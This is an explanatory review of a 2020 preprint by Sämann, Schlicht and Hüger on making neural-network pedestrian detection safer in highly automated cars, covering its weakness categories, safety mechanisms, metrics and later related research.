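# Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger's 2020 Strategy for Safer Neural-Network Perception in Automated Driving

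## The paper, its authors and the problem it addresses

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of where the road runs, which objects are vehicles and where people are walking. Developers mostly build it from deep neural networks (DNNs), many-layered models that learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, proposed a way to make these networks safer in cars that drive without constant human supervision. They sorted the networks' weaknesses into five categories, collected countermeasures from every stage of development, and grouped the measurements that should show whether the countermeasures work. The paper is short and conceptual,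 with two diagrams and no experiment.

Timo Sämann worked in Kronach for Valeo Schalter und Sensoren, a German subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Valeo. Peter Schlicht and Fabian Hüger worked for Volkswagen in Wolfsburg. Schlicht was a pure mathematician who had become an AI architect, and Hüger was an electrical engineer. Sämann's field is visual perception with deep learning. According to the organisers' page of SAIAD, a workshop series on safe AI for automated driving, he led projects at Valeo on making neural networks safer while he worked on a doctorate at the Technical University of Ilmenau. He was the workshop's main organiser in 2019 and 2020. It usually takes place at CVPR, one of the largest conferences on computer vision. CVPR's *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains (SAIAD)* still lists him first among the organisers in June 2025, while CVPR's *Safe Artificial Intelligence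 for All Domains* (2026) lists two colleagues and not him. In later papers he worked on two of the countermeasures listed in 2020, detecting unfamiliar input and correcting overconfident predictions.

As far as the record shows, the strategy was published only as a preprint. Sämann and colleagues posted it on arXiv on 20 February 2020, in a single version, and the entry carries no journal reference. Nagel (2022), with Sämann as co-author, writes in *KI-Absicherung*, Valeo's final report on the research project behind the paper, that the team had submitted it to the main CVPR conference by the end of 2019. One passage of that report still describes the paper as under review, but the closing list of publications gives only the preprint. The paper did not appear at the conference's SAIAD workshop either. The Computer Vision Foundation (CVF) lists thirteen workshop papers in *Safe Artificial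 Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2020), four of them with Schlicht and Hüger as co-authors, but not this one. Later papers cite the preprint.

### Why a pedestrian detector is hard to specify and test

A network that finds pedestrians in a single camera image takes in a grid of numbers, about six million for a two-megapixel colour picture. It outputs a list of rectangles, each with a score between 0 and 1 for the network's confidence that the rectangle contains a person. It computes this list using millions of adjustable parameters. To set them, engineers run the network on images on which people have already drawn the correct rectangles, measure how far off the network's rectangles are, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The software that plans the car's path and applies the brakes then uses the list of rectangles, not the picture. If a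 pedestrian is missing from the list and no other sensor detects her, the software will not brake for her.

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification. For example, an airbag controller must fire within a set number of milliseconds once deceleration passes a threshold. An engineer can trace that requirement to particular lines of code and test values just above and below the threshold. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, because the word has to cover a child in a snowsuit, a man whose head alone shows above a parked car, and someone bent over a pushchair in the rain. In practice the training images serve as the specification, so any case they omit is also missing from the requirement, and nothing flags the omission.

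Code review does not help much either, since the code is generic arithmetic and the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which mean nothing individually. That leaves testing. Engineers can hold back some labelled images and count how many pedestrians the network finds in them, but the resulting rate applies to similar images and cannot safely be extended even to small variations of the same image. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, a research institute's account of the project in which the paper originated, identifies as a central difficulty that a minor change to the input can lead to a completely different result. Two passed tests on either side of the airbag threshold let an engineer infer a good deal about the values beyond them, but passed tests on a network do not justify the same inference.

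### Automation levels, operating conditions and the safety case

Missing a pedestrian is more dangerous when no driver is supervising the car who could catch the mistake. SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a human could drive). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout and is responsible for catching its mistakes. At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task under set conditions, and the driver only has to take over on request. At Level 4, it also copes by itself when something goes wrong, again within set conditions. Highly automated driving (HAD), the term in the paper's title, means that the system does the driving task and no person continuously supervises it, so it starts at Level 3.

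The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a driving system is meant to work. A shuttle that runs at low speed on a campus in dry weather has a much narrower ODD than a car meant for all German city streets. Evidence that a pedestrian detector is good enough for the shuttle is therefore only weak evidence that it is good enough for the car.

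That evidence goes into a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Gauerhof, a safety researcher whom Sämann and colleagues thank for discussions, explains that the function must not exceed an acceptable residual risk, which need not be zero. For the pedestrian detector, the argument might start from a goal for the whole car, such as a limit on collisions with pedestrians. It would then derive a requirement for the network, such as how rarely it may miss someone at a given distance, and support that requirement with test results and design records. Sämann and colleagues accept both statistical results and well-documented design processes as evidence. They add that a considerable part of the argument has to deal with the network's errors, and they want to contribute to that part. A safety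 case is hard to reuse for another product. In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a talk on an industry white paper of the same name, Lanyi and Syguda (2019), two engineers from the supplier Continental, warned that a complete case depends heavily on the specific ODD and always needs additional measures of its own.

### What the standards lacked in 2020

Carmakers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken cable, a flipped bit in memory or a bug in the code. But a pedestrian detector can run exactly as its developers built it and still overlook a woman in a dark coat at dusk. An ISO committee presented ISO/PAS 21448 at the beginning of 2019 to address hazards like this, which come from the limits of a function that works as designed. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

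SOTIF covered machine learning, among other technologies with limited performance, but according to Sämann and colleagues only up to SAE Level 2, where a driver still monitors the system and can step in. They also found its treatment very general, short on technical depth and of little practical use. They concluded that the existing standards should be extended or new ones started.

Two other documents came closer to what they wanted. One was UL 4600, then a draft, which its developers presented as the first comprehensive safety standard for autonomous products. The other was *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a joint white paper by carmakers and suppliers. Sämann and his co-authors credit both with many useful guidelines and requirements, but object that neither gives a concise overview of where the weaknesses of neural networks come from. By contrast, they saw machine-learning research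 as plentiful but confined to subfields, such as explaining networks' decisions or defending them against manipulated images, with hardly anyone studying how the subfields connect.

This review of the field takes up only a few paragraphs, and the authors do not go through any of the documents clause by clause. Their general complaint was common enough at the time. SAIAD's *2nd Workshop on Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2020) said that existing standards did not consider AI in sufficient depth. *KI Absicherung*, a page by the Munich research institute fortiss about its work in the same project, says that established safety processes do not transfer easily to machine learning. These sources are hardly independent, since Sämann ran the workshop and fortiss worked in the project. But the basic point about ISO 26262 does not need much outside support, because it follows from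 what the standard counts as a fault.

### The project behind the paper

KI Absicherung, translated as "AI-Safeguarding" in the paper's acknowledgement, was a German research project that ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. It was part of an initiative of the VDA, the German car industry's association. Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *KI-Absicherung* (2020) gives a total budget of €41 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy paid €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. The 25 partners at the time of the press release were four carmakers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), six suppliers including Valeo, Bosch and Continental, eight technology companies and seven research institutions. Bär's *KI Absicherung*, a participant's summary, instead gives 24 partners and four external ones.

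The project aimed to produce an argument, complete enough to convince a certification body, that an AI component in a highly automated car is safe. To keep this manageable, the partners chose one function as their example, pedestrian detection from camera or lidar data. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, specifies that the detector works on single frames, so it judges each image without using earlier ones. One group of partners built the detectors. A second produced computer-generated street scenes to train and test them, including situations that a test fleet would seldom meet. A third developed methods for examining and improving the networks, a fourth assembled the safety argument, and a fifth managed the project and talked to standards bodies. The project dealt with the single component, while a sister project dealt with the chain of functions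 in the complete vehicle.

The strategy paper came out of the third group. Nagel describes how several partners, mainly Valeo, spent months on a diagram of performance indicators that grew to about sixteen A4 pages, and refers readers to the paper for a description of the diagram's main points. The paper went online in the project's eighth month. The partners had planned to have first implementations of all their classes of safety methods by month 18, to first derive safety requirements from the safety goals by month 24, and to evaluate every method by month 32. Most of the work that could have tested the strategy was therefore still to come when the three authors wrote it. The final report nonetheless lists the publication as the result that fulfils one of Valeo's planned goals, developing a strategy for making AI algorithms safer.

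### Structure, sources and stated limits

The paper has seven sections. After an introduction and a brief review of related work, Sämann and colleagues describe the networks' weaknesses, which they call "DNN insufficiencies", and divide the causes into those inherent in current AI technology and those that developers introduce. A short section distinguishes an error of the network, such as a missed pedestrian, from a failure of the whole driving system, such as needless braking. The longest section covers the countermeasures, or safety mechanisms, in order of development, from designing the network to maintaining it on the road. The last two sections present four groups of metrics and a conclusion that lists future work.

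Judging by their titles, 28 of the 36 references are to machine-learning methods. Five concern safety: three standards documents, a 2017 conference paper by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann on safety cases for machine learning in highly automated driving, and a 2018 work by Czarnecki on safety analysis for automated vehicles. The rest are a collection of readings on nature and nurture, from which the authors borrow their division of causes, and two works on the prospects of human-level AI. ISO 26262 and *Safety First for Automated Driving* appear in the text but not in the list. The selection is lopsided for a paper meant to connect two fields, though it fits its authors' backgrounds. Hüger and Schlicht co-wrote three of the machine-learning papers, all on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel of an image to a class such as road or person. One tests how well a redundant group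 of networks, in which "students" learn from the output of a "teacher", withstands manipulated images. Another weighs the consequences of different kinds of mistake, and the third uses the spread of a network's scores to predict where it has gone wrong.

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger describe their main contribution as a strategy for making DNN-based perception safe in highly automated driving. They warn readers not to take it for a comprehensive and valid strategy that industry can use, and in the conclusion they call it a "first draft" on the way to an industrial consensus, which was also the project's declared goal. Yet they claim that their five categories of weakness are comprehensive, and they equate reducing the weaknesses with increasing safety. They support neither claim with measurements. They trained no network for the paper, used no dataset and compared no mechanisms; where they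 mention an effect, such as greater robustness after a certain kind of training, they rely on other people's publications. They also leave open which mechanism helps against which weakness. Their second diagram has three arrows between the two, but according to the caption, the concrete connection "remains part of future work".

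## Classifying the weaknesses of a perception network

Sämann and colleagues place every weakness in the middle of a causal chain. An insufficiency is a systematic weakness in the network that comes from the technology ("inherited") or the development process ("acquired"). It stays latent until input data, called a triggering event, expose it. The network then produces an error, a measurable malfunction. The error may lead to a failure of the whole driving system, depending on how critical the situation is and what system surrounds the network.

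Suppose a team records its training images on summer days, so that hardly anyone in them wears a long dark coat or walks at dusk. That gap is an acquired reason for a weakness in the network, which recognises people poorly when they look unlike those in the training images. The weakness doesn't show on a sunny street. Then a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk, and the camera image of her is the triggering event. The network outputs no rectangle for her, which is an error. If no other sensor detects her and the car does not brake, the driving system has failed.

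Many errors do less harm. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that travels at 30 km/h and overlooks a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to cover that distance, so the network has many more images in which to detect her. Even at close range, a miss in a single image may not matter, because pedestrians do not vanish for a few milliseconds and tracking software can fill the gap. Several misses in a row are much more serious. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes another harmless error, in which a network mistakes an unfamiliar road sign for a different one that also requires the car to stop, and the car stops as it should.

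The chain also explains why weaknesses are hard to find. They can be measured only on data that trigger them, so a network can pass a long test because the images contained no triggering event.

### The five categories

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger sort weaknesses by where an engineer has to look to notice them. Lack of generalization and lack of robustness appear when the input changes, lack of explainability when someone asks how the network works internally, lack of plausibility in the output, and lack of efficiency in the hardware demands.

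Lack of generalization means that accuracy falls when the input data follow a different distribution from the training data. The distribution can change within the operational design domain, for instance through new weather, car brands, wall decorations or clothing, or outside it, as when a network trained on European-looking cities has to work in Asia. Changing the camera lens, mounting angle or lidar sampling rate also lowers accuracy, even if the street looks the same to a person.

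Lack of robustness covers errors caused by perturbations of the input. Everyday examples include dust, raindrops and squashed insects on a sensor, and data packets lost between the sensor and the network. The paper also includes adversarial attacks, which use patterns that people hardly notice or find unsuspicious but that can completely change the network's output. An attacker can apply these patterns as stickers to objects in the street or to the camera lens.

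Lack of explainability means that nobody can say rigorously which features of an image led to a decision, or which rules the network applied. Engineers also cannot directly check what the network has learned about how a typical pedestrian looks.

Lack of plausibility covers outputs that make no physical sense, such as a pedestrian in an impossible position or an object of an impossible shape or size. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger also include confidence scores in this category. Networks sometimes give a false prediction a high score, and modern ones tend to be overconfident in general.

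Lack of efficiency relates to computing time, memory, and the number of operations and parameters. Its effect on safety is partly indirect. A highly automated car runs many functions on limited hardware, so a large network may leave no capacity for a backup network.

### Inherited and acquired reasons

Inherited reasons for a network's weaknesses, the "nature" side of the division, lie in the principles on which current AI works. Sämann and colleagues doubt, for example, that these principles can reproduce common sense, which they think would help to improve networks fundamentally. They leave that problem to artificial general intelligence, a field that often takes the human brain as its model. Citing a 2018 survey of AI researchers, they consider short-term success unlikely, so they accept the inherited reasons as given and do not address them further.

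Acquired reasons, the "nurture" side, cover everything developers can influence once they have settled on the technology. They include the specification of the ODD and the data, the network's topology (how its layers connect), the training, and the post-processing. Mistakes in any of these reinforce the weaknesses. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger count topology as acquired, although developers fix it before the network has learned anything and it might therefore seem innate. All topologies, they claim, rest on the same underlying principles, so choosing among them is just another development decision.

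This division depends on what an engineer can change, which is practical but does not establish where a weakness comes from. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, adopt the five categories and the words "nature" and "nurture", yet they count intrinsic architectural properties as nature, and biased data, insufficient training and poor labelling as nurture. They also point out that a lack of explainability can have either origin, since it may result from poor documentation and tools or from the statistical character of the networks.

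The low estimate of progress from 2020 is now outdated. In the survey that Sämann and colleagues cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform human workers at every task was 2061, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey put the date at 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey did. Developers can also now give a car some common sense without waiting for a new kind of AI. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a driving system that handles rare situations, which driving data barely covers, by using a pretrained vision-language model, a network with general knowledge from images and text. On the spatial questions about real scenes in *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, though on simulated scenes people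 did better than the models that weren't trained for the task.

Newer models still have versions of the old weaknesses. The best of eight models in *HumanSightBench* (2026) solved 65.6% of visual questions that people can solve, even with three attempts at each. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested thirteen driving models on cause and effect in traffic. The best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, four scored below chance, and reasoning in language did not correlate with planned driving across models. A fluent explanation from such a model is therefore poor evidence of how it will drive. Engineers may still reasonably take the basic technology as given, but no longer on the grounds that progress on common sense is far off.

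### The claim of comprehensive coverage

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger claim that the five categories are comprehensive but do not derive this. The ordering by input, inner workings, output and hardware comes closest, because a weakness presumably has to show up in one of these places. But this does not show that the one or two weaknesses they name for each place are the only ones.

The boundaries between the categories are also loose. Rainy weather falls under generalization and raindrops on the lens under robustness, though a single shower produces both. The paper lists adversarial stickers under robustness, but an image containing one also differs from the training data, which is how the paper defines a generalization problem. Pavlitska and colleagues mention adversarial conditions under both headings.

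Overconfidence is an odd fit for the plausibility category. A pedestrian ten metres tall is obviously wrong, but a confidence score of 0.99 looks fine until someone checks how often the network is right when it gives that score. Willers and colleagues explain that networks of a common type can produce arbitrarily high confidence for data far from their training data, so overconfidence is also related to generalization.

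A lack of explainability does not fit the causal chain, in which an insufficiency produces an error when certain data trigger it. A network that nobody can explain might still detect every pedestrian, but engineers cannot trace its mistakes or verify what it has learned. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore call this weakness "not directly hazardous". Willers and colleagues avoid the problem by defining "safety concerns" more broadly, as either direct roots of a functional weakness or black-box characteristics that make safety hard to assess.

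Overlaps between categories do little harm in practice. Abrecht and colleagues accept them in their own list because one countermeasure can then address several concerns. Gaps are worse, since engineers who work through a list will not look for what it omits. In the same year, Sämann co-wrote a paper with a different list of four categories, so he does not seem to have regarded these five as final.

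### Two lists of sources

Willers and colleagues at Bosch dated their paper 23 January 2020, four weeks before the strategy appeared. Both teams worked in KI Absicherung and knew each other's thinking. The Bosch engineers thank Schlicht for reviewing their paper, and Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger thank two of the Bosch engineers for discussions. The two teams still arrived at quite different lists.

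The Bosch list has nine concerns:

- data that do not approximate the real world well
- changes in the world over time
- incomprehensible behaviour
- unknown behaviour in rare critical situations
- unreliable confidence information
- brittleness, which includes adversarial attacks
- test data that are not properly separate from training data
- dependence on the quality of labels
- metrics that take too little account of safety

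The last three concerns lie outside the network, in the data it learns from and the way engineers evaluate it. Willers and colleagues also assign countermeasures to each concern, a step that Sämann and his co-authors left for future work. Willers and colleagues list five for brittleness and one for label quality, but concede that nobody yet knows when a concern has been sufficiently mitigated.

Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first Bosch list, later expanded it to fourteen concerns after feedback from safety and driving experts. To help a company assign each concern to the right team, they sorted the concerns into four groups: the open world in which the car operates, the data, the characteristics of the network, and analysis and evaluation. They say the strategy paper focuses on properties that networks lack. They look instead for the sources of the weaknesses, because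 the same wrong output can have different origins that need different remedies.

The table shows where five problems belong in each scheme.

| Problem | Sämann and colleagues | Willers and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor labels | No category; an acquired reason | Dependence on labelling quality | Data |
| Test images too similar to training images | No category | Inadequate separation of test and training data | Data |
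| Overconfident scores | Plausibility | Unreliable confidence information | Network characteristics |
| Adversarial stickers | Robustness | Brittleness | Network characteristics |
| Slow computation | Efficiency | No separate concern | Evaluation |

Labels are poor if, for example, the people who draw the rectangles routinely skip pedestrians half hidden by parked cars. The network then learns to skip them too, and because the test images probably have the same omission, its mistake is scored as correct. The strategy paper would count this as an acquired reason, although it doesn't mention labels when it describes those reasons. It mentions them only later, when it suggests metrics for the accuracy and consistency of the "ground truth", the answers against which engineers train and test. An engineer who starts from the paper's five categories would notice poor generalization to half-hidden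 people and then have to work back to the cause, which has its own entry on the Bosch lists.

The five categories have an advantage when engineers have a finished network and want to know what to examine. They also include plausibility and efficiency, which the first Bosch list did not treat as separate concerns. Abrecht and colleagues do not think efficiency deserves its own category and treat late output as one more property to evaluate. By contrast, Schwalbe's 2023 overview lists both items alongside the Bosch concerns. It also moves generalization later in the causal chain, as the weakness to which the various concerns lead. The Bosch list grew from nine to fourteen entries, and Schwalbe's overview had to merge lists, so it is doubtful that any of these lists was complete when it was written.

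### The categories in a risk assessment

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner needed a list of weaknesses for a combined study of safety and security, but found no generally accepted one. They judged the properties in ISO PAS 8800, a newer standard on AI in road vehicles, too broad for perception, and those in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 too loosely tied to the technical behavior of networks. They chose the five categories because these describe weaknesses that are specific to neural networks and lead directly to safety and security risks.

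Their method joins two procedures that carmakers already know, the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and the threat analysis from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. It has six steps:

1. Define the system, here a camera-based perception module in a car of at least Level 3.
2. Work out how each weakness could impair the module's function, and what an attacker could target: the sensor data, the network's behaviour or its outputs.
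3. Describe the resulting hazards and threat scenarios.
4. Assess the risks. For hazards, this means severity, exposure and whether a driver could still control the situation; for threats, it means impact and feasibility.
5. Classify the risks by level.
6. Set safety goals and decide how to treat each threat.

The researchers rated generalization and robustness as high security risks in every scenario. In one robustness scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They rated the impact as high because the attack could cause a crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker must get physically close to the vehicle. They rated explainability and plausibility as medium risks. They considered plausibility attacks hard to carry out because monitoring could detect an object that makes no sense in the scene. They consider implausible outputs more of a security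 problem than a safety problem. They rated efficiency as a medium risk for scenes that change fast enough to slow the network down, and a low risk for delays in passing its output to the planning software.

The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement. The ratings are not backed by incident data or a wider panel of experts. The researchers also take the five categories as their starting point and do not test whether they are complete. The boundary between generalization and robustness is loose in the threat scenarios too. An attacker who puts a previously unseen object in front of the car exploits a lack of generalization, while one who places a specially crafted object in the scene exploits a lack of robustness.

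## Choosing safety mechanisms and measuring their effect

Sämann and colleagues list about fifteen safety mechanisms in seven stages. Most get a short explanation and a reference or two.

### From design to maintenance

The first stage is the network's topology. An automatic architecture search tests many layouts and keeps those that score best on chosen criteria. The authors suggest adding safety metrics to these criteria, which might turn up designs nobody has thought of. Engineers also choose a class of network. Most perception networks are convolutional. They detect the same small patterns all over an image but don't use the previous video frame. Recurrent networks carry information over from earlier frames, so they can use the fact that a pedestrian rarely vanishes from one frame to the next.

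The topology stage also includes redundancy. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks that differ in architecture, sensor data or training. A slow but robust network can serve as a reference for a faster one, and if one network fails, another can take over. Sensor fusion gives a network data from several sensors, often camera and lidar, to combine their strengths.

Preprocessing means improving the training data. In adversarial training, engineers add images manipulated as an attacker would. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger report that this makes networks more robust, to a degree that depends on how many such images engineers add and how they generate them. They cite two papers for this. The one on ensemble adversarial training fits the claim, but Ganin and colleagues' 2016 paper on "domain-adversarial" training is about domain adaptation. Its method trains a network to extract features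 that do not reveal which dataset an image came from, so that what the network learns on one dataset carries over to another. The second preprocessing mechanism, data augmentation, enlarges the training set with cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured copies of images, or adds noise.

In the training stage, engineers can change the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They might increase the penalty for missing a pedestrian who is in the car's path. The authors warn that the class weighting with the best benchmark scores is not necessarily the safest. In student-teacher training, the student learns from the teacher's output instead of human labels, so engineers can use very large amounts of data.

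Postprocessing contains a single mechanism, calibration, which makes a network's stated confidence match how often it is right. The simplest method is temperature scaling. For each possible class i, a network computes a raw score z_i, and the usual formula for turning scores into confidences gains one extra parameter, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Engineers choose the temperature, T, using labelled images that they kept out of training. Suppose the network gives part of an image a score of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background". Its confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.94 at T = 1 but only 0.74 at T = 2. "Pedestrian" still ranks first, because dividing every score by the same positive number does not change their order. For the same reason, if the network had wrongly given "background" the highest score, it would label the pedestrian as background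 at every temperature. Temperature scaling can therefore correct confidence but cannot recover a missed object. It can also cause the planning software to ignore an object that the network detected. If the software ignores detections below 0.8 and nobody adjusts that limit, it will ignore the pedestrian in the example at T = 2. Sämann, Hammam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* that the method also tends to fail when conditions change, since T can fit the familiar data too closely.

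The fifth stage is testing, validation and verification. Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. An expert might see from a heatmap that a network recognises pedestrians only by certain body parts, and so expect it to miss people when those parts are hidden. Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves safely for every input in a defined set, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. The authors considered formal verification methods too limited in 2020 because they dealt mainly with simple tasks, relied on unrealistic assumptions and did not scale to state-of-the-art networks. The authors also recommend testing in an "adversarial fashion", by searching for complicated scenes or small disturbances that confuse the network.

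Online monitoring takes place while the car is driving. Uncertainty modelling adds an estimate of how much to trust each output. One method processes the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the outputs vary, but the repeated processing takes time. Out-of-distribution detection looks for input unlike the training data. If it works reliably, the car can respond to such input, for instance by slowing down.

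The last stage, maintenance, begins when something changes, such as the camera model. Recording and labelling a new dataset is expensive, so the authors recommend transfer learning, which adapts the existing network to the new sensor with little or no new labelling.

### Which mechanism helps against which weakness

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger leave the link between mechanisms and weaknesses to future work, but it can be partly reconstructed from their descriptions of the mechanisms. In the table, "stated" means that a mechanism's description names the weakness or a symptom that the paper lists under it. "Inferred" means that the link follows only from how the mechanism works.

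| Mechanism | Generalization | Robustness | Explainability | Plausibility | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | – | – | – | – | Inferred |
| Recurrent networks | – | – | – | Inferred | – |
| Ensembles | Inferred | Inferred | – | Inferred | – |
| Sensor fusion | Inferred | Inferred | – | – | – |
| Adversarial training | – | Stated | – | – | – |
| Data augmentation | Inferred | Stated | – | – | – |
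| Loss function | – | Inferred | Inferred | – | – |
| Student-teacher training | Inferred | Stated | – | – | Inferred |
| Calibration | – | – | – | Stated | – |
| Heatmaps | Inferred | – | Stated | – | – |
| Formal verification | – | Inferred | – | – | – |
| Adversarial testing | Inferred | Stated | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty modelling | – | – | – | Stated | – |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Stated | – | – | – | – |
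| Transfer to new sensors | Stated | – | – | – | – |

A mark in the table can mean that the mechanism only reveals the weakness rather than fixing it. Heatmaps and out-of-distribution detection work this way, so someone or something else has to act on their results.

Robustness has the most stated links and efficiency has none. Several mechanisms make efficiency worse; for example, an ensemble of four networks needs about four times the computation of one. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Sämann co-wrote, fills this gap with methods for compressing networks: pruning, which removes parts of a network, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. Plausibility has two stated links, but both concern confidence scores. No mechanism deals directly with a pedestrian of impossible size, although a simple height check would catch one.

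No stage deals with specification either, although it is among the acquired reasons for weaknesses. If nobody thought to require images of children in snowsuits, augmentation will produce more copies of the images the team already has. When objects change their appearance or entirely new kinds of object appear, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger say that a network must learn the new class without getting worse at the old ones, but that they cannot recommend a mechanism. They also leave open how a car should detect and report its own failures and how engineers should trace the causes.

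### Four groups of metrics

Engineers need metrics to compare safety mechanisms and to provide evidence for a safety case. Sämann and colleagues divide these metrics into four groups.

Prediction quality metrics compare the network's output with the correct answers. A common one is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of an object divided by the total area the two cover. Engineers can also use these metrics to test robustness or generalization by adding disturbances to the test images or changing them in other ways.

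Efficiency metrics include running time, the number of operations and parameters, and storage size. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger point out that a safety mechanism may itself use computing resources, so engineers should state whether they measured the network alone or together with its mechanisms.

Data metrics assess datasets, for example on how completely and densely they cover the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger knew of no solid method for measuring this coverage. Other metrics would check the accuracy of labels or the realism of computer-generated images.

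The paper uses an odd definition of safety metrics, which doesn't depend on whether they measure danger. They differ from prediction quality metrics in that engineers calculate them with mechanisms that rely on the network's internal structure, such as heatmaps or uncertainty maps. A score for how neatly a heatmap covers a pedestrian would therefore count as a safety metric, while a count of missed pedestrians directly in front of the car would not. The authors acknowledge that safety metrics had hardly been researched and fell short of what the car industry needs.

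### Weighting errors by danger

More recent work usually starts from the consequences of an error. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each mistake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 (R − Δv · t))

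where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car travels at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, towards a person standing in its lane. If the network overlooks her at 50 metres, the car would need to brake at about 1.1 m/s², which is gentle. At 10 metres it would need 7.1 m/s², an emergency stop. An ordinary count treats the two misses alike.

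For a missed object, the researchers record the highest deceleration required during the miss. For a phantom, an object that the network reports but does not exist, they multiply the average deceleration by the duration, so a long-lasting phantom scores worse than a brief one. A third metric measures how sharply the car would have to steer. They tested three perception systems on two public driving datasets and found that 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their danger thresholds.

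Their results also show why a single ranking can mislead. For cars in the nuScenes dataset, phantoms from BEVFusion, which uses camera and lidar, would have reduced speed by a total of 4,723 m/s, compared with 60,242 m/s for the lidar system AB3DMOT. But BEVFusion missed more cars, and its total for missed objects was about 29% higher. Which system is safer therefore depends on how much weight needless braking gets relative to missed cars.

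The calculation behind the danger scores ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical on nuScenes were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics to find cases that deserve a closer look, and advise against using them for certification.

Other researchers have looked for a link between metrics and accidents. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) presents a metric based on simple conditions for the predicted boxes and compares it with the collision rate in simulations where the car reacts to what it perceives. This comparison supports the metric better than a plausible formula alone would, but it is only as good as the simulation. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from faulty object detection and faulty lane detection in one score, which identified dangerous errors that conventional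 metrics had missed. All three metrics work on a system's outputs, so none of them would be a safety metric by the 2020 definition.

### Weight fusion as a test case

Sämann himself later tested a mechanism that shows how hard such measurements are to interpret. Ensembles tend to improve accuracy and calibration but are slow, because the car has to run every member. Sämann, Hammam and colleagues instead merged two trained networks into one by averaging their parameters:

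θ = α θ₁ + (1 − α) θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two networks, and α sets the first network's share of the average. The merged network runs as fast as a single one. The researchers hoped that each network would compensate for the other's weaknesses. Merging works only if the two sets of parameters are fairly similar, since otherwise the average may be useless.

They tested the method on semantic segmentation, with three network designs and two datasets of street scenes. One design would not train properly on one of the datasets, which left five combinations. They trained each combination four times from scratch, changing only the random starting values, which gave six possible pairs of networks to merge. The table shows the average result over the six pairs for DeepLabV3+ on BDD100K, with α = 0.1.

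| Metric | Merged networks | Change from single networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 62.24% | +1.10 points |
| Precision | 75.28% | +2.92 points |
| Recall | 72.69% | −1.34 points |
| Calibration error | 0.034 | −0.031 |

Precision is, for example, the share of pixels labelled "person" that really show a person. Recall is the share of real person pixels that the network finds. So the merged networks raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the pixels they should have found.

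IoU can rise even when a network finds fewer of a pedestrian's pixels, because it counts both missed pixels and false ones. If an image has 100 person pixels, and a network finds 80 of them but wrongly labels 40 others as "person", its IoU is 80 / 140, or 57%. If a merged network finds only 78 but reduces the false ones to 25, its IoU is 78 / 125, or 62%.

It is therefore not clear that the merged networks are safer. The recall figure is an average over all classes, from sky to bicycles, and the paper does not break it down, so the missed pixels may or may not belong to people. IoU for people did improve, but the example shows that this is weak evidence that the networks are safer. The number of missed pixels also does not determine how many pedestrians are missed. Missing the edge of a coat is harmless, but missing the same number of pixels on a distant child could mean missing the child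 altogether.

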